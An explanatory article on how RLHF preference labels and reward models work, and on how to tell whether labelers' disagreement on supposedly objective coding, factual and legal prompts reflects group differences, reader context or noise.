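# Group-Dependent Preferences in Coding, Factual and Other Supposedly Objective Prompts

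## How preference labels are made and why some prompts are called objective

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, in stages. A model first learns to predict text and then to follow instructions. Developers then adjust it using judgments, called preference labels, about which of its answers are better. This stage is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People supplied the labels at first, but other AI models now supply many of them. The better answer to a prompt about code, facts, law or medicine sometimes depends on the reader's expertise, country or culture, and an AI model's label may then suit one kind of reader without anyone noticing. Yet AI labels seem safest for these prompts, because most people would expect one answer to be best for every reader.

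### From a comparison to a change in behaviour

The basic unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of two answers to one prompt and a label marking the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how developers collect these pairs. A developer samples two answers, preferably from a recent version of the model in training, since different models write in different ways. A labeler, who may be a person or an AI model, reads both and picks one. Many interfaces offer a graded scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and a scale with an even number of steps rules out ties. Training usually uses only which answer was preferred, not how strongly.

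A preference label is relative, so one answer becomes the "chosen" answer even if both are wrong or both are right. When both are right, the choice must depend on something other than correctness, such as clarity, length, tone, or how well the answer fits the labeler's interpretation of the question.

Nobody can label every answer a model might write, so developers fit a reward model, a model that learns from preference pairs to score new answers. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. The standard way to connect scores to labels is the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives the probability that a labeler prefers answer A to answer B when their scores are r_A and r_B:

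$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. Then e^1.5 is about 4.48, e^0.5 is about 1.65, and 4.48 / (4.48 + 1.65) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that labelers choose A about 73% of the time. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same prediction, because it depends only on the difference between the scores.

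Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the total penalty across all pairs small. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the label collected. In the example, that is 0.31 if the labeler chose A and 1.31 if the labeler chose B. If 73 of 100 labelers choose A, the best-fitting gap is about 1, whether all 100 lean mildly towards A or 73 always want A and 27 always want B.

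The scores then act on the language model. It writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this process can drift into odd text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

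Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the model in training and π_ref its starting version. The KL term measures how far apart the two models' answer probabilities are, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that distance.

This step can greatly amplify a modest preference. At the mathematical optimum, the odds of the model producing A over B are the starting odds multiplied by e^((r_A − r_B)/β). Suppose labelers prefer A to B by 73 to 27, which corresponds to a score gap of 1, and β is 0.1. The multiplier is then e^10, or about 22,000, so a model that used to produce the two answers equally often would almost never produce B. Real training runs stop short of the optimum, but they shift the odds in the same direction.

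### People, AI labelers, rubrics and automatic checks

In 2025 and 2026, developers got preference judgments from four kinds of sources, often combining them. The two most common were human and AI labels, and Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisier but less biased than AI labels.

Annotators bring knowledge that isn't in the prompt, such as the rules where they live or which explanation they could follow. They also get tired, reward long answers and flattery, and misjudge material outside their expertise. The data format then records only part of what they noticed. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) points out that the major public preference datasets either use one annotator per item or merge several annotators' judgments into one label. It cites an analysis of MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets with several annotators per item. In that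 analysis, annotators disagreed on over 30% of examples, and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases.

An AI labeler is a language model used in place of a person to compare or score answers. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, the labeler receives a prompt, two answers marked A and B, and a written principle, and it outputs the letter of the better answer. With the right tools, an AI labeler can also search the web and run code. Neither an AI labeler nor a human one can see who is asking. When a prompt has unstated context, meaning it omits a fact about the reader or place that the best answer depends on, the labeler has to make an assumption. A varied pool of people will make different assumptions, whereas a single model will tend to make the same one each time. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any difference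 between the probability that the AI prefers an answer and the probability that people prefer it. Collecting more labels from the same AI averages out noise but does not reduce this bias.

A rubric is a written list of criteria that a person or, more often, a language model uses to grade answers to one prompt. Lambert prints one for a museum curator's request for five mysterious ancient artifacts. Its hard rules include listing exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period, and its softer principles include coherence and the absence of irrelevant detail. Rubrics are valuable because anyone can read the standard and object to it, but they cover only what their writers foresaw. According to *C2* (2026), most rubrics come from human annotators or proprietary models, and most training methods assume that the rubric is correct. If a rubric lists one country's rule as essential,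 an answer that is correct for another country fails.

Automatic checks involve no judgment. A unit test runs a piece of code on chosen inputs and compares the output with the expected one, and a maths checker compares final answers. Such checks take little effort to run and are hard to dispute, but as *RubricHub* (2026) notes, they need a task with a clear ground truth, which is why developers turned to rubrics for everything else. They also miss errors that appear only on inputs they don't test. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined speed improvements written by coding agents, including 30 that maintainers had accepted into software projects. Nearly half of the 30 changed the program's behaviour on inputs that their tests never reached. In 17 of 28 cases, the accompanying tests also passed on the old, slow code, so passing them was not evidence of a speed-up. Unit tests also don't measure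 whether the person who receives the code can read it.

Preference datasets often combine human and automatic labels. For *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test set for reward models in law, legal annotators wrote rubrics, fixed rules scored checkable tasks such as predicting a criminal sentence, and a proprietary model scored the rest. A human annotator then reviewed each pair, and the set includes only pairs on which the human and automatic verdicts matched. This gives clean labels but removes every pair on which the person and the machine disagreed, some of which may have had two defensible answers. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes another approach, HyPER, which predicts how well a reward model would perform with different mixes of human and AI labels and uses those predictions to decide in advance whether a human or an AI will label each comparison.

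### Why some prompts count as objective

The idea of a single right label predates chatbots. Xu and colleagues trace it to early language-processing tasks, such as identifying names in a text. Researchers assumed that these tasks had one correct solution, which experts could supply, and that disagreement meant someone had made a mistake. They later applied the same assumption to tasks that fit it less well. For example, they regarded natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, as objective until they found systematic disagreement among annotators.

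In preference data, prompts tend to be called objective when part of the answer can be checked, such as whether code runs or a date is correct. An objective prompt is therefore one that developers treat as having one best answer for every reader, whether or not it does.

Cost is the first serious reason to give such prompts to AI labelers. Lambert estimates that an AI label costs less than one cent, while a human label costs at least a dollar and sometimes more than ten. Labeling a million pairs would therefore cost less than $10,000 with AI and at least $1 million with humans. The savings also let teams run repeated experiments that few could otherwise afford.

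Another advantage of an AI labeler is consistency, since it applies the same instructions to every pair, no matter how many it labels or when. But Lambert also cites studies in which language models judged inconsistently or favoured their own answers, so this advantage is easy to overstate. Sampling a verdict many times and taking the majority helps with the inconsistency but not the favouritism.

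AI labelers can also be more accurate than crowd workers. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, compared an AI fact-checker with 475 online workers on 1,918 sentences from real answers by Google's Gemini model. The AI broke each sentence into claims, searched the web for evidence and took a majority verdict over 50 attempts. Its verdicts matched reference labels from high-quality human raters 87.7% of the time. Individual workers, who were not selected for fact-checking skill, matched them 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among the workers did so 80.6% of the time. On plain matters of fact, this is a nearly decisive reason to use AI labelers if a developer's realistic alternative is an untrained crowd.

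On hard cases, the 280 sentences where the AI's own attempts agreed least, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, below the human majority's 71.3%. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) used only harder material, 3,957 items from datasets that had reliable answer keys and on which current models still made many mistakes. Anthropic's Sonnet model scored 65.3% and committees of three people scored 62.5%. On 12.7% of the items, the committee was right and the model was wrong. Mistakes by people and by a model also overlapped less than mistakes by two different models (correlations of 0.41 and 0.60), so a second AI labeler is a weaker check on the first than a person would be.

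Both experiments scored everyone against a fixed answer key, so they measure who finds the right answer when there is one. They provide little evidence about prompts where the key should change with the reader.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) bears more directly on that problem because it reports objective and subjective preferences separately. Researchers at the company Skywork AI assembled 40 million preference pairs. People labeled a small "gold" portion, and language models and reward models labeled most of the rest. The researchers then relabeled the gold pairs using several methods and counted how often each method matched the original human label.

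| Method | Objective | Subjective |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| Language models with human curation and similar gold examples | 93% | 84% |

Language models alone trailed people by 13 points on subjective pairs and by 6 points on objective ones, where the case for using them is supposed to be strongest. Combinations of people and models did best, so these figures support AI labelers under human guidance much more than AI labelers alone.

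The way pairs were split limits what the objective column can show. Language models first tagged each pair for objectivity and for how controversial its label was likely to be, and human annotators corrected the tags on the gold pairs. This comparison counted pairs with non-controversial labels as "objective" and pairs with potentially controversial labels as "subjective". When people checked 500 of the models' tags, they agreed with 87.4% of the objectivity tags and 90.6% of the controversy tags. Across the collection, the models tagged 74.8% of pairs as objective. In effect, a pair was counted as objective if a language model, and then a member of a team of fewer than 20 annotators, expected little disagreement about its label. A prompt whose answer depends on the reader's country would also be counted as objective if neither the model nor the annotator considered other countries.

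Other choices make the higher rows look better. The annotators gave priority to objective, uncontroversial pairs and dropped any pair they could not decide. They made the gold labels with access to search engines and language models, which disadvantages people working without them. The examples behind the 93% came from the same gold labels, so part of that figure may reflect skill at imitating this particular team. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people may differ over style, tone and level of detail even when a ground-truth answer exists.

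Most taggers, human or AI, would probably label these three prompts objective. A request for a function that parses 03/04/2026 leaves open whether the day or the month comes first. A question about how much notice a tenant must give leaves open which country, state or region's rules apply. A request to explain a stack trace, the list of function calls a program prints when it crashes, leaves open how much the reader knows about programming.

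## Separating the parts of an answer that can vary by group

The questions about the date 03/04/2026, the tenant's notice period and the stack trace all have checkable answers, but a labeler choosing an answer still has to guess something about the reader. A good first step is to split what the labeler judges into three parts and ask whether sensible readers could want different things from each part.

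The three parts of an answer are the factual core, the unstated context and the presentation. Anyone can check the factual core once they know the context. Presentation means length, depth, order, format and style, which can vary while the factual core stays the same. For the tenant, the factual core is the notice period in one particular place, the unstated context is which place and probably which type of tenancy, and the presentation is the choice between a bare number and a paragraph of exceptions.

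Unstated context is the easiest part to miss, because labelers can fill gaps without noticing. To study such gaps, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, started with the questions a careful expert would ask before answering, each with several realistic replies. Their list of commonly missing details includes the reader's expertise, location, age, profession and cultural background, and the desired length, format and level of detail. A checker can use the same method, trying the replies one at a time. If a new reply changes which statements are true, the factual core depends on unstated context, but if it changes only how much to explain or in what order, readers differ over presentation.

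Gaps like these are common. Malaviya and colleagues gave three language models 3,580 queries from five test sets, and all three classified 1,881 of them (53%) as needing more context. A model also classified 27% of the queries as closed-ended, meaning they call for a specific, concise answer, like a question about the capital of France. Even that figure probably overstates the share with one best answer for everyone, since the answer to a closed-ended question like "What is the drinking age?" depends on the country.

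Supplying a missing fact doesn't always settle the answer. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes ambiguity, where a word has several separate meanings, from vagueness, where it has one meaning with no exact boundary. "Harmful" is ambiguous because it can mean physically or emotionally harmful, and saying which removes the ambiguity. "Tall" is vague because there is no exact height at which it starts to apply. Similarly, naming the country may establish that a notice period is two months, but it won't establish what counts as "reasonable" notice.

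### When naming the place ends the dispute

Suppose two labelers disagree about the drinking age, one choosing "21" and the other "18". When they learn that the reader lives in the United States, both choose "21". They had disagreed because they made different assumptions about where the reader lived, not because they wanted different things from an answer, and each original answer was correct for a different place.

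Now suppose two labelers compare two explanations of the stack trace. Both know that the reader is a beginner and agree that the explanations are accurate, but one prefers a worked analogy and the other wants the fix in the first line. Learning more about the program would not resolve their disagreement.

Only the stack-trace dispute is strictly about preferences. The labeler who chose "18" held a belief about where the reader lived, and correcting that belief reversed the label. This difference matters when developers combine labels. If 70% of labelers prefer the fix first, that is some evidence of how many readers would like it that way. But if 70% assume the reader lives in the United States, developers learn only what labelers assume, not which law applies to the next reader. Expertise falls between these cases. It is a fact about the reader, so stating it can end a dispute, but it mostly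 changes how the answer is presented.

A preference pair doesn't record which kind of dispute produced its label. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, explain why with the idea of hidden context, which is anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input. Let z be the hidden context and u(A, z) the value of answer A given z. Leaving out exact ties, the share of labels favouring A is then an average over z:

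$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\mathbf{1}\{u(A,z) > u(B,z)\}\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 when A is worth more than B and 0 otherwise. The variable z could be the country a labeler had in mind, the labeler's taste or a moment's inattention. Labelers choose A 70% of the time whether 70% of them assume the United States or 70% prefer short answers, so the reward model learns the same score gap in both cases. More labels make the 70% estimate more precise but don't show which cause produced it.

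Averaging can also select an answer that serves readers badly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with plentiful comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the learned scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. Suppose 60% of labelers assume the United States, 40% assume the United Kingdom, and there are three candidate answers:

| Answer | Value to a US reader | Value to a UK reader | Average value | Average share of comparisons won |
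|---|---|---|---|---|
| "21" | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 | 60% |
| "18" | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 40% |
| "21 in the US, 18 in the UK" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% |

For every reader, the answer that covers both countries is nearly as good as the best one, and it has by far the highest average value. But "21" wins the most comparisons, because a comparison records only which answer a labeler preferred, not by how much. The reward model would therefore give "21" the highest score.

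Contradictory labels can also lead reward models to rely on spurious cues such as text format, as Liu and colleagues found in early experiments that mixed pairs with opposite preferences. Writing down beforehand which preference each pair was meant to express helped to avoid this and improved the labels that the language models produced.

Malaviya and colleagues tested how much less raters disagree when they know the context. They showed people pairs of answers with and without a set of follow-up questions and replies. Agreement among three raters rose from 66–71% without this context to 71–75% with it, depending on which models had written the answers, and to 74–76% when those models had also seen the context. Only one of the six increases for human raters was statistically significant, whereas agreement among AI raters rose by a clear 8 to 11 points when only the raters saw the context.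 A two-to-one split already counts as about 67% agreement, so people probably still divided on most pairs. Missing context explains some of the disagreement over everyday prompts, but much of it remains when raters have that context.

### What people disagree about in real preference data

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on the causes of disagreement, and is the source of the figure of over 30% that Xu and colleagues cite. It uses individual annotators' labels from two datasets for which only combined labels had previously been public. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the answers in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated the helpfulness of each answer in about 12,000 pairs, and the paper treats the difference between an annotator's two ratings as that person's preference.

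Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging when annotators chose different winners, unless every preference was slight or a tie. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In the held-out test sets, annotators strongly preferred opposite responses in 74 of 500 MultiPref pairs (15%) and 69 of 576 HelpSteer2 pairs (12%).

To find the causes, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes into ten categories. Three of them then independently labeled 50 new pairs from each dataset and could assign several causes to a pair. Their agreement on the full set of causes was moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.59 and 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The table regroups the ten causes under the three parts of an answer, with refusals kept separate.

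| Part of the answer | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated context | Prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Presentation | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Presentation | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Presentation | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Presentation and reader's expertise | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Factual core | Errors and made-up content | 14% | 24% |
| Refusals | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
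| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |

Causes related to presentation are the most common, and verbosity is the most frequent single cause in both datasets. The percentages come from small samples and rely on researchers' interpretations of other people's choices, so differences of a few points mean little.

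None of the categories in *Diverging Preferences* covers the reader's country, and the data were unlikely to reveal one. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports that all of its dataset's annotators were in the United States, and that its developers removed non-English prompts and tried to filter out any containing code. Annotators in the United States would presumably have agreed that the drinking age is 21. *Diverging Preferences* is good evidence that people disagree for reasons other than error, but it is little help in estimating how often the better answer changes between countries.

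Zhang and colleagues next tested whether reward models' predictions reflect the disagreement. They trained models on each dataset's majority labels and measured the probability each model gave to the answer it scored higher. On MultiPref, this averaged 0.79 for pairs on which annotators agreed, 0.80 for diverging pairs and 0.82 for pairs with strong preferences on both sides. On HelpSteer2 the averages were 0.75, 0.72 and 0.73. If the predictions had reflected the disagreement, they would have been closer to 0.5 on the divided pairs. Models trained on every individual label were less confident overall, but on MultiPref they were still about as confident on diverging pairs as on agreed ones (0.66 and 0.67).

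A language model acting as judge did no better on MultiPref, where it named a winner for 74% of pairs on which annotators disagreed and 73% of those on which they agreed. On HelpSteer2 the figures were somewhat lower, at 57% and 65%. On underspecified prompts, the judge gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to answers that covered several readings and 6.9 to answers that asked the user to clarify. A developer who trains a model to ask which country the user means could therefore see the model's scores fall.

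As a remedy, the researchers had reward models predict a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single number. To test how well a model detected disagreement, they measured how often it ranked a random pair of answers on which people's preferences diverged as more divisive than a random pair on which they agreed. Guessing would give 50%. The single-number models they trained scored 44–49%. The best models that predicted a spread reached 62% on MultiPref and 65% on HelpSteer2, which is better but still weak.

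Later work has mostly refined this picture. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reanalysed both datasets and found that ratings often form clusters or opposite camps instead of scattering a little around an average. An average with a margin around it describes two camps badly. We would expect clusters if labelers held different assumptions or settled tastes, but the clusters don't show which explanation is right or whether the camps match any group of readers.

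Other results suggest that some splits may not reflect real differences between people. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared the scores each person gave to similar prompts. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings from many countries, the median annotator gave conflicting scores, at least 15 points apart, on more than half of these pairs. In PluriHarms, a dataset about harmful content, the figure was about a third. Some of these changes may have been reasonable because the prompts weren't identical, but people this inconsistent will also disagree with each other by chance.

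*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) dropped the forced choice. For each of 107 locally relevant prompts, three people from a pool of 20 Malaysians judged whether each of three answers was acceptable. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by a majority, and a label naming one winner would have discarded the others. Random acceptance would have produced a similar result. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if each had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved answers. The study shows that people often find several answers acceptable when they can judge each one separately. But the 79% alone doesn't show that the accepted answers reflect different cultural or regional viewpoints. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of that.

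It is doubtful that newer AI labelers can even predict disagreement. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested 60 setups across three tasks. Models that had learned to reason from automatically checkable rewards got worse at predicting how people would divide, but prompting ordinary chat models to think step by step helped. Getting better at finding the one right answer may therefore make a model somewhat worse at noticing that people want different answers.

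### Two classes, one scale or several dimensions

How a developer interprets these results depends on what "objective" means. One view is that every prompt is either objective or not. This division is practical because developers have to send each prompt to a unit test, an AI labeler or a person, and the clearest cases are easy to sort. Experiments in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) partly support this view. A model trained on competition maths with an automatic answer checker scored 29.9 on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended chat. Training on the same prompts with a reward model instead of the checker raised the score only to 34.3, presumably because maths answers differ little except in the final result.

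A binary "objective" tag would describe prompts poorly if people or training signals still distinguished between answers that had passed the correctness check. That is roughly what happened when the same researchers used checkable web questions from many fields. Changing the reward raised the score from 35.1 to 47.8, so answers to those prompts could be better or worse in ways other than correctness, which the tag would have hidden.

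Another view places tasks on a single scale from objective to subjective, with agreement between labelers as the natural measure. Kraus and Kroll (2025) make a good case for this scale in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*. One end has tasks such as counting how often "Susan" appears in a document, where disagreement means that someone made a mistake. The other end has tasks such as identifying sexist language, where people draw on their own experience and disagreement is information worth keeping. Guidelines can define the tasks in between well but not completely. Researchers can use the scale to decide when to resolve disagreement and when to preserve it, and it includes intermediate cases that a division into two classes would miss.

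Agreement is an unreliable way to place a prompt on that scale. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of researchers at UCLA who worked hard to get consistent ratings of television violence. The ratings were consistent, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Filtering can also inflate agreement. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected labels from specialists and reported nearly identical agreement for code (0.897), science (0.894) and general prompts (0.896). But they had kept only the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped pairs with large remaining disagreements, partly because such tasks seemed "overly subjective". The code annotators were also told to check for sufficient comments and established coding style, so some of their agreement was about presentation.

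The single scale fails because prompts with the same level of agreement can need different treatment. *ToxiREX* (2026), a study of toxic comments, separated disagreements caused by mistakes from those that existed "in name only" because the other answers were also correct. An agreement score counts both kinds the same way. The drinking age is a stronger objection, because the same prompt would produce near-perfect agreement in an American pool and far less in an international one.

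The remaining view is that objectivity belongs to parts of an answer rather than to the whole prompt, so a single answer can contain a checkable date and a debatable level of detail. HelpSteer2's annotators rated the same answers on five attributes, so agreement can be compared part by part. In the final data, agreement was 0.79 for correctness, 0.55 for verbosity and 0.43 for complexity. Filtering exaggerates this gap because it removed pairs on which people disagreed about helpfulness, which is closely correlated with correctness. But the order was the same in the first round of collection, when agreement was 0.47, 0.34 and 0.29.

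Some training methods already work this way. *Open Rubric System* (2026) splits the reward for an answer into a checkable part and a comparison on subjective qualities. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) shows that a plain correctness check is a rubric with one criterion, so a method built for several dimensions works as well as that check on a prompt that has only one.

Separate dimensions may barely matter in practice. The main evidence is that correctness and overall helpfulness had a correlation of 0.94 in HelpSteer2, so one number captured most of what annotators cared about. This is a serious objection for data in which many answers are wrong. It is weaker when both answers in a pair are correct, because correctness then can't decide between them, and such pairs should become more common as models improve. It would be more damaging if labelers changed their correctness ratings when only the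 formatting changed, because the parts would then be inseparable in the labels themselves.

The view with several dimensions is the most useful of the three for checking whether the better answer depends on the reader, because it is the only one that separates a missing country from a preference for short answers.

### Four prompts, part by part

| Prompt | Factual core | Unstated context | Presentation |
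|---|---|---|---|
| What is 17 + 25? | 42 | Almost none | Bare result or worked steps |
| Write a function that sorts a list | Correct order on every valid input | Programming language, sort order, reader's experience | Comments, naming, built-in call or written-out algorithm |
| What is the drinking age? | The limit in one named place | Country or state, type of drink, buying or drinking | Bare number or list of exceptions |
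| Which country does this disputed border area belong to? | Who administers it, who claims it, what treaties and courts have said | Reader's country, and whether "belong" means control or legal title | Order of the claims, names, map style |

The sum is about as objective as a prompt can be. If one answer gives 41 instead of 42, an automatic check can supply the label. If both give 42, any remaining preference is about presentation, and a child learning to carry digits may well want steps that an accountant would find tedious.

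Tests can check most of the sorting function's core, but only after someone decides what "sorted" means. This is simple for numbers, but the alphabetical order of names with accented letters varies by language. The choice between a built-in call and a written-out algorithm is partly a matter of style, but much of it depends on whether the reader is shipping software or studying for an exam. Any remaining disagreement among readers with the same purpose and experience is a preference.

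The legal drinking age depends almost entirely on context. Two labelers who give different numbers should agree once they know the place and whether the question is about buying alcohol or drinking it at home. If they still disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and they can settle it by looking up the law.

Some historical disputes are resolved once people specify what they are talking about. Chua and colleagues give the example of Malaysia's independence, which can be dated to 1957 for the Federation of Malaya or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. Someone who accepts one date can accept the other. A disputed border is harder because people on both sides may know exactly which area and which sense of "belong" the question means, and still each regard their own answer as fact. Naming the reader's country determines the correct answer for a drinking age,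 but for a disputed border it only helps predict which answer the reader expects. The disagreement is not a matter of taste either, since some of it can be checked, namely who controls the area, who claims it and on what grounds.

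## Testing whether disagreement follows groups or is noise

Suppose 60% of labelers choose one of two correct answers and 40% choose the other. Careless labels, stable individual taste and a group-dependent preference could each produce that split. To tell these causes apart, a developer needs repeated labels from the same people, many labelers for each pair of answers, and a record of each labeler's expertise and location.

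| Source of disagreement | Same person, same pair, days later | Same person, similar pairs | Other people in the same group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless labels | Choice often changes | No pattern | No pattern |
| Stable individual taste | Choice mostly stays the same | Same leaning | As divided as everyone else |
| Group-dependent preference | Choice mostly stays the same | Same leaning | Lean the same way more often than outsiders |

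### What repeated labels show

The simplest check for noise is to ask the same people again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared chatbot answers to their own questions, then repeated the comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). This rate was 74% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

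Suppose everyone has a settled preference and each label matches it with probability q. Two labels from one person on the same pair then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². This equals 0.68 when q is 0.8, meaning one label in five doesn't match the labeler's own preference. Two people with identical preferences would then disagree on 32% of pairs. The sample is tiny, and people may be more consistent about code than about personalized answers. But unless people label some pairs twice, a developer can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from this inconsistency.

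A person's stable taste shows up when they label many different pairs. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied four annotators who judged how pairs of sentences were related and explained each judgment. A classifier correctly identified the annotator 57% of the time from one annotation and 96% of the time from the average of 50 annotations, compared with 25% by guessing. Much of that signal probably came from how people wrote their explanations, so labels alone would reveal less.

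*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) estimated several sources of variation at once, using 500 items that the same four people had judged and then reviewed two months later. When an error was defined as a label that differed from the consensus, errors varied mostly between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's scale) and less between people (0.30) or rounds (0.22). When an error was defined as a label that the same person later rejected, almost all the variation was between people (1.19, against 0.05 between items). Whether the variation appears to come from the items or the people therefore depends partly on how errors are defined.

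### Two groups behind one 60% figure

Suppose 100 beginners and 100 experienced programmers compare two accurate explanations of a stack trace. Answer X goes through the trace step by step, and answer Y puts the fix in the first line. If 80% of the beginners and 40% of the experienced programmers prefer X, the pooled figure is 60%. The pooled figure would be the same if 60% of each group preferred X.

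Recording who belongs to which group separates these cases. The gap is 40 percentage points, and its standard error, the typical size of the chance error in that estimate, is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100} + \frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{100}} = \sqrt{0.004} \approx 0.063$$

The gap is therefore more than six times its standard error of 6.3 points, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 28 to 52 points. If both groups preferred X at the same 60% rate, chance would produce a gap of 14 points or more in about one in 20 experiments.

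Preference datasets often have only a few labels per pair. With two beginners and one experienced programmer, the same formula gives a standard error of 57 points, which is larger than the gap itself. Even the most suggestive result, with both beginners choosing X and the experienced programmer choosing Y, isn't convincing. It would occur 38% of the time if the groups differed as described and 14% of the time if they didn't. If nobody recorded the groups and labelers came at random from an equal mix, we couldn't tell from three labels whether the groups differed, because each label would have a 60% chance of being X in either case.

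A developer needs about 20 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5% significance level if 80% of one group and 40% of the other truly prefer the same response. That rises to about 90 per group for 70% and 50%, and about 370 for 65% and 55%. Combining many pairs with three labels each can reveal an average gap, but it can't show which pairs have one, and gaps in opposite directions cancel out.

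### A model with terms for labeler, item and group

When people label many pairs, a logistic model can estimate all these influences together. X has to mean the same kind of answer throughout, such as the one with more explanation. Let p_ij be the probability that labeler i chooses X on item j, where an item is one preference pair:

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \mu + b_j + a_i + (\gamma + d_j)\,g_i$$

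Here μ is the overall leaning towards X, b_j is the extra appeal of X on item j for everyone, and a_i is labeler i's own taste. The variable g_i is 0 for beginners and 1 for experienced programmers, so γ is the average difference between the groups and d_j is how far item j departs from that average. The model gives a probability of choosing X, which allows for careless or wavering choices. Someone with a probability of 0.8 still chooses Y one time in five.

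In the stack trace example, ignoring individual taste, the beginners' 80% corresponds to a log-odds of 1.39 and the other group's 40% to −0.41. The group difference γ + d_j is therefore about −1.79, so the odds of choosing X are six times higher for beginners. If both groups chose X 60% of the time, the difference would be zero.

The d_j term matters most for supposedly objective prompts, though it is easy to leave out. Suppose the reader's country creates an 80-point gap on 5% of pairs and no gap on the rest. The average gap is then only 4 points, and a model with γ alone would make country look unimportant. Estimating d_j requires many labelers from each group to label the same pair. Some of them should label it twice, because a single label can't distinguish a settled opinion from a mistake.

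Chew and colleagues warn that specialists and novices can disagree as groups because specialists know more, not because both views are valid. If experienced programmers reject an answer because they spotted a bug, they have found a factual error. A developer should therefore verify both answers before treating a gap between experts and beginners as a difference in preference.

### Ways the test can fail

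The most damaging mistake is to treat repeated labels from one person as if they came from different people. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) demonstrated this in *Who and What?* by reproducing an earlier analysis of how offensive people found Reddit comments. The data contained 13,036 ratings from 262 people. In a model with a term for each comment but none for each labeler, the effects of age, race, gender and education were significant. For example, people aged 25–29 rated comments 0.30 points lower than the reference age group on a five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.045.

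When Maurer and colleagues added a term for each labeler, that difference stayed at 0.30, but its standard error rose to 0.16 and it was no longer significant. Every other significant demographic effect also lost significance, as standard errors grew about 3.5 times. Each person had given about 50 ratings, so this increase means that one person's 50 ratings carried roughly as much information about demographic groups as single ratings from four different people.

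Testing many groups at once also produces false discoveries. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no real differences, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 64%. Developers can choose the groups in advance, use a stricter threshold, and confirm any result with new people. Maurer and colleagues approximated that last step by splitting another dataset's annotators into two similar halves, and only about half of the effects appeared in both.

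A statistically significant association can also be weak. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of labels for election-related posts, found that workers' area of residence was significantly associated with every type of label, but only weakly (Cramér's V of 0.08 to 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1). Even the significance is doubtful, because the tests counted about 3,000 assignments, while the labels appear to come from only 34 workers.

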